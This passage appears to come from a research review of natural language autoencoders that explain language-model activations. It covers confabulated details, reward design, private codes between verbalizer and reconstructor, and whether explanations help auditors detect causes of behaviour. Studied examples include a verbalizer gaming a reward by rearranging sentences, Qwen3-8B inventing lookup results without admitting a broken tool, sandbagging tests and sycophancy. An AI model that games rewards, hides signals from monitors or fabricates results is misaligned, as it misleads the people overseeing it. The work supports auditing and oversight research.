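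The rising error rate does not necessarily contradict Anthropic's flat one. Small models and short explanations may have caused the rise, as they may have caused the decline in plausible claims that Zhang and Turner found. Haiku also assessed only verifiable claims, whereas DeepSeek may have marked some claims as unsupported because the text does not settle them. But even Anthropic's flat rate is no evidence that training for reconstruction makes the claims more accurate.

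### Deleting claims and looking for repetition

The reconstructor might still help readers sort true claims from false ones. If a claim does not reflect the activation, deleting it should barely increase the reconstruction error. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time and measured the increase in error. On average, deleting a true claim increased the error more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim related to the text increased it more than deleting an unrelated one. The results for individual transcripts were noisy, so the team considers the reconstructor only a weak check on any single claim.

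Claims were also more likely to be true if they recurred at nearby tokens. The team tested this by running the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counting how often the claims made at the final token appeared at the earlier positions.

This makes sense if many confabulations are random. The verbalizer samples a new explanation at each position, so an invented name will often change from one token to the next, while a subject that the activations encode will keep appearing. But checking for repetition can't catch a systematic error, because neighbouring activations are similar and the same verbalizer describes all of them. If it tended to call every Korean chronicle the Joseon Wangjo Sillok, that title could appear at all ten positions even if it were wrong.

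Based on these tests and their experience in audits, the team reads explanations for themes rather than individual claims, gives more weight to a specific claim when it appears at several tokens, and checks factual claims against the original text.

Choosing among several explanations of the same activation helps only a little. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* describes an experiment in which a judge with access to the truth picked the most accurate of five samples. This lowered the share of false claims only from 74.7% to 68.8%, because accurate samples were rare.

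### How false details help reconstruction

False details can be more than harmless decoration. In July 2026, the LessWrong post *Anthropic's NLA(Natural Language Autoencoder) is mostly confabulated... until I fixed the reward* described an NLA for Qwen 3.6-27B with an FVE of 0.413. A language-model judge found no support in the text for about 90% of its names, numbers and quotations. The post's author then rewrote 400 explanations in two ways. One version replaced these specifics with others of the same category, and the other kept them but changed the topics and style. The author repeated the test on Anthropic's public NLAs, which scored 0.712:

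| What the rewrite replaced | Change in FVE, Qwen 3.6-27B | Change in FVE, public NLAs |
|---|---|---|
| Names, numbers and quotations | −0.219 | −0.394 |
| Topics and style | −0.072 | −0.103 |

In both cases, replacing the specifics cut the score by more than half. In one sample, changing Bing Maps to Stripe and Redmond to Austin lowered the score by 0.89, while changing the "geospatial" framing to a financial one lowered it by only 0.003.

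An example from Lek and colleagues suggests how a wrong name can be useful. The source text gives the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The Qwen NLA's explanation contains several wrong names, including "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". These still indicate that the text has just given somebody's real name, and both surnames resemble the ending of Grizzell. A reconstructor could learn to use such resemblances, which would be lost if the names were replaced with unrelated ones.

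The experiment on Qwen 3.6-27B supports the conclusion that the concrete words in an explanation matter more for reconstruction than its general framing. It does not show how much of the effect comes from false names, because the specifics also included quotations, and in NLAs for open models a quotation of the last few tokens contributes a large part of the score. The two rewrites may also have changed different amounts of text.

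*Train the Model, Not the Reader* seems at first to reach the opposite conclusion. It tested 1,517 specific claims from the released Qwen2.5-7B NLA by changing them, one at a time, to false alternatives. Only 2.1% of the changes lowered the score by more than 0.05, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect reconstruction. The true share of claims that matter is probably higher, since the method detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Even so, the paper concludes that an explanation's score comes from its gist.

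The two findings are compatible if the details matter collectively but training does little to correct any single one. Suppose an explanation mentions Berkeley, Loyola and several other American universities. Replacing one with a Canadian university leaves the overall impression intact, but replacing all of them changes it. The same paper also found that masking every content word reduced the score from 0.84 to 0.04, whereas paraphrasing reduced it only to 0.75, which fits this account.

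These tests depend on careful editing. The first editing model followed its instructions only 68.4% of the time. Most of its faulty edits also altered the surrounding text, which made the reconstruction appear about seven times as dependent on individual claims as it was. The published figures come from a different model, whose edits were valid 99.3% of the time.

Denamganaï provides a geometric reason why a single false word costs so little. In the released Qwen2.5-7B NLA, the rebuilt vector is typically about 22 degrees away from the original activation. Changing one token moves the rebuilt vector by about 1.6 degrees, but almost at right angles to the existing error. For an exact right angle, the new error follows from

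cos(new error) = cos 22° × cos 1.6°

which gives about 22.06 degrees. Similarly, someone standing 22 kilometres from a town who walks 1.6 kilometres sideways ends up only about 60 metres farther away. The calculation agrees with the average increase of 0.06 degrees that Denamganaï measured after falsifying one claim. Extrapolating from edits of up to 16 tokens, it would take about 62 changed tokens to move the rebuilt vector as far as its existing error.

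The reconstructor sometimes comes to depend on a particular falsehood. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* shows this with small models trained on artificial stories, where every true detail is known. In one story, Mia visits a forest and carries a compass. The verbalizer's explanation put her at a market with a mirror and scored 0.94. Changing "mirror" to another object lowered the score, so the reconstructor was using the false word as a signal.

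Such codes appeared in all five runs with standard training. To confirm that they were private to each pair, the study substituted a reconstructor that had never trained with the verbalizer. The share of coded words that affected the score fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims still affected it. Nobody has shown that Anthropic's NLAs use such codes, but substituting the reconstructor could reveal any that exist. A faithful paraphrase might not, because a code can survive it.

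### Identifying an activation and rejecting a false account

Denamganaï distinguishes between using an explanation to identify the activation it describes and using it to tell a true account of that activation from a false one. Training rewards an explanation for identifying a single activation and never requires it to rule anything out. However, a person overseeing a model often needs to decide which of several competing accounts is true.

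The experiment used the reconstructor in place of this person. The reconstructor turned each candidate account into a vector, and the experiment selected the account whose vector was closest to the original activation. This setup favours the NLA because a human monitor would not have the original activation for comparison, and because the reconstructor was trained with the verbalizer.

To test whether the NLA's explanations identify the conversations they describe, Denamganaï compared the verbalizer's explanation for each of 40 conversations with eight explanations of other conversations. The right one won all 320 comparisons. Denamganaï also compared explanations with copies in which one claim had been falsified, for example by changing "trademark" to "copyright". The original won 60.2% of the time, little better than chance (35 conversations, 95% interval 47.1% to 72.8%).

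The reconstructor could still use the edited explanations. When picking the right activation from 40, it succeeded 94.9% of the time with a falsified explanation and 95.0% with an original. There may also be a weak preference for the original claims. Mechanical word substitutions that didn't deliberately falsify anything gave results between 48% and 51%.

The test treats the verbalizer's explanation as the true account, which is a serious problem. Lek and colleagues found that 92.6% of the claims from the released Qwen2.5-7B NLA were unsupported or contradicted. They used different texts, so the rate in Denamganaï's conversations may be lower, but many of the original claims were probably false. In those cases, the edit replaced one falsehood with another, and even an ideal judge of truth would have had no reason to prefer the original. This would pull the result towards 50%.

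The experiment is therefore good evidence that the reconstructor barely responds when one claim changes, but weaker evidence that it cannot distinguish true claims from false ones. A better version would first check each claim against the conversation and falsify only the true ones.

Another possible reply is that the information is present but comparing angles fails to extract it. Denamganaï trained a small classifier on the reconstructor's output, and it distinguished original explanations from cosmetically altered ones with a score of 0.903, compared with 0.533 for the simple angle comparison. But cosmetic changes preserve the meaning, so the classifier may have learned to recognise rewording. It has not yet been tested on the falsified explanations.

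For claims about the text, a monitor can also avoid the problem by reading the conversation. Denamganaï acknowledges this but did not test how well a monitor would do with only the transcript. The experiment is mainly useful as a warning about claims that can't be checked against a transcript, although it included no such claims.

### Does identification amount to explanation?

Šekrst and Geld use an example to defend their distinction between identifying an activation and describing it correctly. They consider the explanation that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and represents the model's decision to soften bad news. The first part identifies the activation, and the second characterises what it does.

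If the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from the first part of an explanation alone, the second part adds nothing to the score. Deleting the second part, or replacing it with the false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only as far as it changed the rebuilt vector. A false description that led to the same vector would score as well as a true one.

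Šekrst and Geld see support for this in Anthropic's deletion test, where the false claims most useful for reconstruction were those closest to the subject of the text. They argue that if the reconstruction score measured truth, all false claims would be equally dispensable. In their view, the score measures how close the words come to the right region of activation space, and true claims do better on average only because they usually come closest.

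The deletion test can also be read another way, because a false claim can be partly right. Someone who wrongly believes that a text mentions the Joseon Wangjo Sillok will still correctly conclude that it concerns Korean history, while an unrelated false claim would not support that conclusion. A score that measured how much of each claim was right would produce the same ordering as one that measured closeness, so the test cannot distinguish between them.

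A explanation's score can be evidence that it is true without guaranteeing it. Tests with paraphrases and translations suggest that the reconstructor mostly interprets words in their ordinary sense. If the verbalizer describes a recipe as a legal contract, the rebuilt vector will probably be much further from the original activation, and the reward will fall. The training signal therefore favours true claims about properties that strongly affect the activation, such as the text's subject, genre or language. This fits the finding that thematic claims are more reliable than details.

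The reply does not help with claims whose truth makes little difference to the vector, including most individual details, or with two characterisations that lead to almost the same reconstruction. Šekrst and Geld accept that changing a characterising word can move the rebuilt vector, but they point out that the score then depends on that movement, not on whether the word is true. Their argument therefore holds for specific claims, though a good reconstruction provides some support for broad ones.

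How often characterisations go unrewarded in practice is still unknown. Anthropic deleted only claims about the input text, so nobody has yet measured how removing only the parts of an explanation that describe a state's role affects the reconstruction.

Šekrst and Geld suggest reporting the identifying and characterising parts of an explanation in separate fields, so that readers can see which part the reconstruction score supports. They would test a sample of the characterisations by intervening on the model, and require such a test before any characterisation goes into an audit record. They would also publish the error rate for checkable claims next to the FVE and treat it as a lower bound on the error rate for uncheckable ones. Publishing the rate would be useful, but the bound may not hold, because claims about reasoning may be broader than claims about names and quotations, and broad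 claims tend to be more accurate.

### Rewarding true claims

Since reconstruction gives so little reason to correct a detail, an obvious remedy is to reward accuracy directly. The author of *Anthropic's NLA(Natural Language Autoencoder) is mostly confabulated... until I fixed the reward* added a simple term to the reward. A program finds the names, numbers and similar items in an explanation and searches for each in the source text:

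accuracy score = items found in the text / items in the explanation

An explanation that mentions Jake and 17 scores 0.5 if only Jake occurs in the text. Over 800 further training steps, the average score rose from 0.124 to 0.417, while the FVE went from 0.413 to 0.419. Ten language-model judges preferred the new explanations 83.6% of the time. Before this change, judges in the same kind of comparison hardly preferred explanations written after reinforcement learning to those written before it.

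This is encouraging because it suggests that many false details are unnecessary for good reconstruction. The verbalizer produced more accurate text that worked just as well. The post has no comparison run with 800 more steps under the old reward, but Lek and colleagues' results make it unlikely that more training alone would have produced the improvement.

Matching strings is a crude test of truth. An explanation can mention two people who both appear in the text and still get their relationship backwards. The verbalizer can also raise its score by leaving out names it might get wrong. More importantly for auditors, the reward discourages correct inferences. The number eight never appears in the prompt about the animal that spins webs. If the activation encoded "eight" and the verbalizer reported it, the program would count the number as an error.

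Bazzani and Mossing used a more flexible judge, Claude Opus 4.8. It received the text up to the position of the activation and four possible continuations sampled from the target model. It could therefore check claims about the text as well as predictions of what would come next. For each explanation, it gave a score *s* from 1 to 9, and the training code added a small bonus or penalty to the reconstruction reward:

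additional reward = 0.0213 × (*s* − 5) / 4

The judge had instructions to reward claims that were specific and correct, and to penalise misquotations and invented details heavily. It was to ignore claims it could not check, including those about the model's inner state. This avoids some of the problems of string matching, though an inference about the text that the judge marks as wrong would still lower the score.

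After 500 iterations of ordinary joint training, Bazzani and Mossing applied this reward for only 50 iterations, phasing it in over the first 25. Claims about the text became substantially more accurate. Most other test results did not get meaningfully worse, but the NLA became less likely to mention concepts that the researchers had added to the activations.

The researchers kept this phase short because they had earlier tried penalising false claims throughout training. False claims became rarer, but the explanations grew vague. For the announcement of Cornell's Korean-language event, the ordinary NLA's explanation wrongly named UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The explanation from the NLA trained with the accuracy reward throughout referred to a "likely university setting" and a "language or cultural contribution". With the short final phase, a judge's vagueness rating rose only from 3.2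 to 3.6.

A simple calculation shows why such a reward encourages hedging. Suppose that a correct name earns one point, a wrong name costs one point, and a vague phrase earns nothing. If the verbalizer has a probability *p* of getting the name right, naming it earns on average

*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1

This is positive only if *p* is above 50%. When the verbalizer gets about one in ten specifics right, it does better by avoiding names, even if the judge gives no credit for vague statements.

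Hedging is partly an improvement, because "likely university setting" is true and doesn't mislead the reader about which university it is. But if the university's name is missing from the activation, no reward can teach the verbalizer to report it, and at best the verbalizer will stop guessing. If the activation contains the name, a reward that penalises wrong guesses too heavily may suppress useful information. Ideally, a builder would use probes to check whether the activation contains the name before deciding how strongly to penalise errors.

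*Train the Model, Not the Reader* also reports an attempt to reward claims that the reconstruction depends on. The verbalizer learned to raise the reward by merging and rearranging its sentences, but an independent check of individual claims found no improvement.

### Changing what the reconstructor learns

Denamganaï proposes adding a discriminative term to the training objective, so that the NLA also has to rank true accounts above false ones. A standard form of such a term is

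loss = average of max(0, γ − score of the true account + highest score of a false account)

The loss is zero once the true account scores better than every false one by a margin γ. Training would teach the difference between "trademark" and "copyright" only if the false accounts differed from the true one in details like these. Denamganaï has not yet trained an NLA this way and suggests starting from the released models.

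This is difficult because someone has to know which account is true. A judge could check claims about the input against the text and produce false variants, but there are still no known correct answers for claims about the model's reasoning. An NLA that learned to reject false claims about universities might not be any better at rejecting false claims about motives.

Lek and colleagues avoid labels by changing the reconstructor's task. They start from a limitation of the usual loss. Suppose that the verbalizer writes the same explanation *z* for several different activations, and let *m* be their average. If all vectors have length 1, the lowest average loss that any reconstructor can achieve for this explanation is

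lowest loss = 2 − 2‖*m*‖

An explanation can add true and useful information without lowering the loss, because the lowest possible loss depends only on the average of the activations that fit the explanation. For example, if four equally likely activations point up, down, left and right, an explanation that amounts to "horizontal" rules out two of them. But left and right still average to zero, so the lowest possible loss is 2, the same as with no explanation.

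Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor the explanation together with a noisy copy of the activation:

noisy copy = *a* × activation + *b* × random noise, where *a*² + *b*² = 1

The reconstructor has to remove the noise, and the verbalizer gets a higher reward when its explanation makes this easier across many noise levels. If the noisy copy leaves "right" and "up" as the likely candidates, the reconstructor can use the word "horizontal" to choose "right". In the four-direction example, the reward for the explanation is now about log 2, or one bit of information.

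On all three models, Flow-NLA produced fewer unsupported or contradicted claims than the ordinary method:

| Target model | Ordinary NLA | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% |

The explanations remained about as useful for classifying the source texts, and they had fewer writing defects. But most of their claims still lacked support, and the new reward, like the old one, does not require it. Lek and colleagues caution that they cannot attribute the whole improvement to the new objective because the runs also differed in other ways.

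*Train the Model, Not the Reader* changes the target model itself. Its method, RECAP, adds small linear classifiers to the target model during training and rewards the model for keeping chosen facts readable in its activations. In the artificial stories, newly trained verbalizers then reported those facts correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared. On Pythia-160M, a small language model, the share of the verbalizer's reported words that were correct rose from 6% to about 45%. Probes recovered the same information better than the verbalizer did, so the paper recommends using probes to check the verbalizer's claims.

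RECAP can't be applied to a finished model without further training, and it covers only facts that the builder chose in advance. On Pythia-160M, most of the gain in readability disappeared within 250 steps of further training without the classifiers. The model may not be using the chosen facts even when they are readable, since altering the activations that held them barely changed its behaviour.

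## Testing whether explanations reveal what the model knows or computes

Suppose an explanation of the activation at "has", in the prompt about the animal that spins webs, mentions a spider. The target model may have inferred the spider by that layer. If so, the verbalizer only has to report what the activation contains. But the activation also holds traces of the prompt, and the verbalizer could recover something like "animal that spins webs" from them and infer the spider itself, as any capable language model would. The explanation is true either way, but an auditor learns something new about the target model only if that model made the inference.

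Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a verbalizer could in principle make inferences that go beyond the activation. Probes and SAEs are less able to do this because they apply only simple operations to the activation. The team speculates that the risk is smaller for an NLA than for a model that answers questions about a whole transcript, because the verbalizer has only one activation to reason from.

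### Whose knowledge a description contains

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2026), Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues call information about a model privileged if inspecting the model's internal states can reveal it but prompting the model cannot. They tested two older methods rather than NLAs. Patchscopes inserts an activation into the prompt of a model with no special training. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains a model to answer questions about the activations at all positions of a text.

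A common benchmark for these methods tests them on facts related to the input, such as the currency of a country it mentions. Li and colleagues put the same questions to a model that received only the input text, without activations. With Llama 3.1 8B, this model answered 64% correctly, the same as LIT and far more than Patchscopes (38%). With Ministral 8B, it did better than both. A good score on this benchmark is therefore no evidence that a method has found information in the activations that couldn't be inferred from the text alone.

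They also showed that a method could get its answers by recovering the text. They trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from its activations, then had an ordinary model answer the questions from the reconstruction. On questions about currencies, this approach scored 82%, compared with 79% for LIT. Reconstruction from a single activation was much less accurate, which gives some support to the NLA team's speculation. Even so, answers based on those reconstructions matched those of Patchscopes in about half the categories, so a rough idea of the text is often enough to answer a simple question.

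To separate what the two models know, Li and colleagues invented people, wrote biographies and interviews about them, and trained the target model on these texts. In the basic version, each person's traits fit the usual associations of their name. A second version shuffled the traits among the people, and a third used fantasy names and traits. A method that reads the target's knowledge should work on all three. LIT named the right country 72% of the time in the basic version, 3% in the shuffled version and never in the fantasy version. In the shuffled version, its answers fit the stereotypes better than they fit what the target had learned.

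Another possible explanation for the failures on shuffled and fantasy traits is that the target's activations held little of this knowledge in a readable form. In a follow-up with at most ten possible answers per trait, a linear probe trained on those activations got only 18% to 38% right. This explanation does not apply to the reverse experiment, where only the verbalizer had learned about the fantasy people. LIT still named the "correct" favourite food 45% of the time. Some of these answers may have been lucky guesses, but any knowledge behind them must have come from the verbalizer.

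An NLA's verbalizer starts as a copy of the target model, so the two usually have the same knowledge. This should prevent the failures that Li and colleagues saw with unfamiliar facts. It also makes the source of a claim harder to trace. If an explanation mentions that spiders spin webs, for example, that fact could come from the target model's activation or from the verbalizer itself, since both models contain it.

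### Anthropic's tests with known answers

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose five settings in which they could anticipate what an activation should contain, and checked whether the explanations mentioned it. Bazzani and Mossing describe one of them, CoT Hints, as using transcripts of about 30 multiple-choice questions, with a black square marking one option in each question. The marked option is always correct in some transcripts and always wrong in others, and the explanation should reveal which. Another, Safety Sandbagging, concerns why an assistant answered as it did, such as whether ethical concern motivated its response to a request about bypassing electronic locks.

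For all three Claude models, the scores improved as training raised the FVE, though some gains were small. On the Classification test, the NLA for Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86%, so most of the ability was evidently there before reinforcement learning began to reward reconstruction. The team suggests that the information the explanations still miss may be absent from the activations at that layer or hard to put into words, or that the test may be noisy.

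The NLA for Opus 4.6 did best on four of the five tests, although it had the lowest FVE of the three. The team warns that this is hard to interpret because the target models differ. Opus 4.6 may have more informative activations, or a verbalizer built from a stronger model may be better at inferring the rest of the text from partial information.

These tests can't distinguish between the two. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that a language model given the full input would probably score highly on all five. They use the tests only to compare NLAs with one another, especially at different stages of training. A good score therefore does not show that an explanation contains privileged information as Li and colleagues define it.

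The strong agreement between explanations and SAE features provides a little evidence that explanations reveal what the model has computed. An SAE can hardly work out the answer to a riddle, so if its feature for spiders is active where the explanation mentions a spider, the concept was probably in the activation. But many of the themes that explanations and features share are already in the text. A feature for Korean history will be active on an article about the Joseon dynasty even if the model has inferred nothing from it.

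### Maths problems solved without written reasoning

If a model has to answer a maths problem immediately, any intermediate steps exist only in its activations. One of Bazzani and Mossing's evaluations relies on this, and they note that it resembles a June 2026 study by Hu and Greenblatt. Hu and Greenblatt used about 900 problems from school competitions in the United States and Hungary, with Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B as the target models. They gave the models ten solved examples, stated each problem five times, which helps a little, and applied the released NLAs to the last activation before the answer.

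The first test compared the NLAs' reconstructions with a baseline, the average direction of the activations on a sample of the problems. For Qwen, this fixed vector was closer to the activations than the NLA's reconstructions were. The next test used a single problem, about how many cans of soup a dollar buys, and changed only the price of a can. Here the average vector was closer to the activations than the reconstructions from any of the three NLAs.

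A negative FVE is unsurprising on such similar prompts, but it means that the NLAs' reconstruction errors were larger than the differences the price made to the activations. Gemma's NLA still responded to the price, whereas Qwen's showed no sign of this. The explanations can therefore contain some information about small differences even when the reconstruction is poor, but researchers can't then use the reconstruction as proof that the explanations capture the calculation.

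#### Invented explanations

Hu and Greenblatt also asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to make up explanations in the style of each NLA, using only the problem statements. Sonnet had no access to the activations, so any reasoning it described was its own. A single invented explanation usually gave a worse reconstruction than a real one, but the best of ten could match it.

The comparison favours the invented text, since it gets ten attempts. If both kinds were equally good, the best of ten would beat a single real explanation in 10 out of 11 cases, so real explanations have an advantage. However, the reconstructor was trained with the verbalizer and not with Sonnet, so some of that advantage could come from training on the verbalizer's style. The result shows that a writer who knows only the problem can match the reconstruction scores of real explanations, but it doesn't establish that the real explanations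 are invented.

#### What the explanations mention

The study then examined the content of the explanations, graded by Claude Opus 4.7. The following figures cover the 123 easiest problems, of which Gemma and Llama each answered 45 correctly:

| The explanation contains | Gemma, correct answers | Gemma, wrong answers | Llama, correct answers | Llama, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer, possibly among others | 84% | 47% | 78% | 38% |
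| The model's answer as the clear favourite | 42% | 0% | 44% | 10% |
| At least a hint of how the model got there | 76% | 14% | 60% | 21% |
| Something like a chain of reasoning | 16% | 1% | 16% | 0% |

In one of the best examples, Gemma correctly gave 2 as the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5). The explanation includes the slope formula, the value "14/7" and the answer 2, along with some wrong numbers. The fraction is the expected intermediate step and doesn't appear in the problem, but a verbalizer that had recovered the two points could also have calculated it.

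One would expect the large gap between correct and wrong answers if the NLA revealed sound reasoning wherever the target model had any. One would also expect it from guesswork, because it is easier to make up a derivation of a right answer than of a wrong one. The gap remained when Hu and Greenblatt considered only explanations from which one could tell Gemma's answer. Across all the problems, 90% of these explanations contained at least a hint of the method when Gemma's answer was right, and 46% did when it was wrong.

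An experiment with an activation oracle for Qwen3-8B makes the guesswork account more plausible. When the oracle received the activations from the problem text, it reliably wrote good-looking reasoning that led to the right answer, seemingly just as often when the target model had got the problem badly wrong. The oracle was evidently solving the problems itself. An NLA may not be able to do the same, because in this case it receives only one activation, from the end of the prompt.

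Auditors often most need an explanation when a model's answer is wrong. Of Gemma's 763 wrong answers, only two had an explanation that identified a mistake with reasonable confidence. In one of these problems, Gemma had to find the smallest *n* for which 2ⁿ + 1 and 2ⁿ − 1 are both composite, and it answered 561 instead of 6. The explanation refers to Carmichael numbers, which are composite numbers that pass a certain test for primes, and 561 is the smallest of them. This convincingly accounts for the error, but Opus easily guessed it from the problem and the wrong answer alone.

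#### What the results cover

Not all of the low rates count against the NLAs. Gemma answered only 15% of the full set correctly and Llama 18%, so the models may often have guessed, leaving no reasoning to report. The models may also compute the answer only in layers after the one the NLA reads. A probe predicted the first token of Gemma's answer about 80% of the time at the last layer, but at the NLA's layer it did no better than always predicting "1". The grades for intermediate values and mistakes are also less reliable than the rest, because repeated runs of the grader often gave different results.

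The study did not include any Claude NLAs. Qwen's NLA did much worse than the other two, but Llama's did no better than Gemma's despite its greater size, so the results give little basis for predicting how well the NLA for Opus 4.6 would do.

### Traits that the model does not report when asked

Bazzani and Mossing provide some of the best evidence that explanations contain information you couldn't get by asking the target model. They looked for facts that help a model predict the next word but that its training as an assistant probably never taught it to state. They chose a blog author's age group, the period in which a book was written, and an essay author's native language, and removed texts that gave away the answer.

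They then asked Qwen3-8B to identify each trait, using 32 different wordings of the question. Qwen3-8B received either the text or only explanations of activations from four to eight random positions in it, with eight samples for each position. It was more accurate with the explanations under almost every wording.

This result comes close to meeting Li and colleagues' definition of privileged information, since none of the 32 wordings got the model to give the information that the explanations supplied. It also counters the simplest version of the objection about recovered prompts. If the verbalizer had only passed on a damaged copy of the text, Qwen3-8B should have done worse with the explanations than with the original text.

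The verbalizer could still be recovering part of the text and describing it well because it has learned to. Claude's descriptions in the warm start presumably often mention a text's style, period or origin, so the verbalizer may have learned to name such traits where Qwen3-8B would not. One could test this by training another copy of Qwen3-8B on the same descriptions, with the text as input instead of the activation. If that copy did as well as the NLA, the NLA's advantage would come from the training and not from access to the activations.

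The result may also matter less for stronger models. Claude Opus 4.8 identified all three traits from the text alone much more accurately than Qwen3-8B did, so an auditor with access to such a model has less to gain from an NLA for Qwen3-8B. To repeat the test on Opus 4.8, researchers would have to find traits that it uses but can't reliably name. Bazzani and Mossing recommend checking for such traits first with any new target.

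#### Invented results

Bazzani and Mossing also tested the NLA on dishonesty. They gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks, such as looking up a licence or finding a citation, with a broken tool that made success impossible. They kept the scenarios in which the model reliably invented the missing information without admitting it. They then applied the NLA near the end of the invented value, and a judge checked the explanations for signs that the model represented the value as fake. Some explanations contained phrases such as "mock license records". The judge found such signs in only about 1% of honest transcripts.

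The low rate of false alarms suggests that the verbalizer does not simply produce these phrases by default. But the transcript includes the broken tool, and the activation may contain information about it. A verbalizer that recovered the failed lookup and the confident answer could infer that the answer was fake without reading that from the activation. The results also varied so much between training runs that Bazzani and Mossing did not use the test to compare different types of NLA.

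### Why the model gave an answer

Auditors often want to know what caused a particular output. If a model agrees with a user's false claim, it may be flattering the user or confused. Bazzani and Mossing built a simple version of this problem from 31 multiple-choice questions. A black square marks the correct option in the first 30 questions and a wrong option in the last. If Qwen3-8B picks the marked option on the last question but answers correctly when the square is removed, the square caused the error. If it gives the same wrong answer either way, the square made no difference.

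A judge then had to use an explanation of the activation at the final square to tell these cases apart. This is harder than Anthropic's test with the same squares, because the transcript shows whether a square marks the correct option but not what the model would have answered without the square.

In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues studied such counterfactual questions on a much larger scale. Three of the four authors had also worked on Anthropic's original NLA report. The team ran target models on real user conversations, had Claude Opus 4.6 flag unexpected behaviour, and edited the prompts to find out what caused it.

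In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a script with a function `randomNum(max, min)`. It wrote that `randomNum(10, 2)` returns values from 2 to 9, but the real range is 2 to 11. The error occurred in 26 of 30 responses. After the researchers renamed the parameters to `a` and `b`, it occurred in only 1 of 30, so the misleading names caused the error.

The researchers turned the experiments into predictions that a given edit would change how often a behaviour occurs. A prediction counted as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and false if it changed it by at most 15. Another model, the predictor, then estimated the probability that each prediction was true. It always had the transcript, and in some runs it could also use an interpretability tool up to five times. When the tool was the NLA, each use returned explanations for up to 32 token positions.

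The score is the AUROC, the probability that the predictor rates a randomly chosen true prediction above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The results for 1,294 predictions about Gemma-3-27B were:

| Predictor | Transcript only | With NLA | With activation oracle | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.808 | 0.810 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.812 | 0.810 | 0.809 |
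| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.654 | 0.784 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and the NLA made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. Tests on Qwen3-8B, with an NLA that Bazzani trained, also showed no gain. Changing the number of tool uses, the number of positions or the instructions did not help either.

#### Why the explanations did not help

The explanations usually mentioned both the feature the edit would change and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. Among 479 edits that changed the behaviour, a judge found an explicit statement of the cause for only three, or 0.6%. Reading the explanations of every token in the transcript, instead of only those the predictor had selected, raised this to 1.2%. Karvonen and colleagues checked the flagged statements by hand, which would catch false alarms but not statements the judge had missed.

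A judge found at least one vaguer clue for 47% of the edits that mattered, but also for 30% of those that didn't. Combining the clues with the predictions from the transcript improved the AUROC by only 0.001.

The explanations changed Opus 4.8's predictions, mostly in that it predicted less often that an edit would change the behaviour. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that changed the behaviour and rose from 74% to 81% on those that didn't.

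The explanations helped the predictor in some cases but not in others. In one case, Gemma misread a piece of decompiled code as a trick to prevent compiler optimization. The explanations repeated this idea at every token and never mentioned decompilers. From this, the predictor correctly concluded that Gemma had memorised the association and would make the same mistake without the surrounding code.

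In another case, a user asked about streamers' goals on Twitch without naming a channel, and Gemma filled in "xqc", which it had copied from a default setting of an unrelated tool. xQc is also a famous streamer, and the explanations mentioned many famous streamers. That theme was reasonable, but it led the predictor to the wrong conclusion. When the predictor had only the transcript, it had identified the default setting as the source.

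Karvonen and colleagues list several limits to what their test can show. Anyone with access to the model could run the edit, so the test is only a proxy for questions that no experiment can settle. Some effects may be impossible to predict without running the edit. The researchers also chose behaviours caused by something in the prompt. NLAs have an easier task when fine-tuning has given a model a secret, because an auditor can look in the explanations for a concept that appears nowhere in the transcript.

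#### Suggesting causes instead of choosing among them

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend NLAs mainly as a source of hypotheses, and the prediction test does not measure how useful they are for that. Karvonen and colleagues therefore examined four cases from the NLA report where explanations had suggested the cause of a Claude model's behaviour. In one case, the model answered an English prompt in Russian. They described only the behaviour to Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, whose training data predates the report, and asked for five possible causes, ten times per case.

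In every case, the cause from the report was among the first three guesses in at least six of the ten attempts, and usually in all ten. The researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which could have made the task easier. Still, the result weakens the argument that the auditors needed an NLA to think of these causes. An NLA could help auditors choose among several guesses, but the prediction test comes closer to measuring that, and the NLA did not help in that test.

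### What further training adds

After the steep early rise in all of Bazzani and Mossing's evaluations, the scores diverged, although the reconstruction reward kept improving. The averages over 12 training runs fall into three groups, and Bazzani and Mossing suggest a different reason for each:

| After iteration 100 | Evaluations | Suggested reason |
|---|---|---|
| Kept improving for most of training | Secret words; concepts added to the activations | Reporting the information is rewarded, but the NLA is still learning to do it |
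| Stayed about the same | Influence of hints; age of blog authors | The activations may contain little more information |
| Declined | Methods for maths problems; period of a book | The activations contain the information, but it contributes too little to reconstruction |

The decline is the most important of these results for anyone training an NLA. If the suggested reason is right, training itself starts to replace such information, once the easy improvements have been made, with phrases that help the reconstruction more.

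Several interpretability tools failed in Karvonen and colleagues' test, which Bazzani and Mossing take as a sign that activations may contain little about what a model would have done without the hint. Sood's *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence but don't report whether it changed* provides evidence against this.

Sood asked a Qwen and a Gemma model opinion questions with and without pressure, such as a claim that most people had chosen a certain option. A model counted as swayed if the pressure changed its answer to the suggested one. Sood then used a simple classifier to try to recover several facts from the words of the NLA's explanation. On 200 survey questions, the classifier identified the model's answer almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.98, but its AUROC for identifying whether the pressure had swayed the model was only 0.58 to 0.60.

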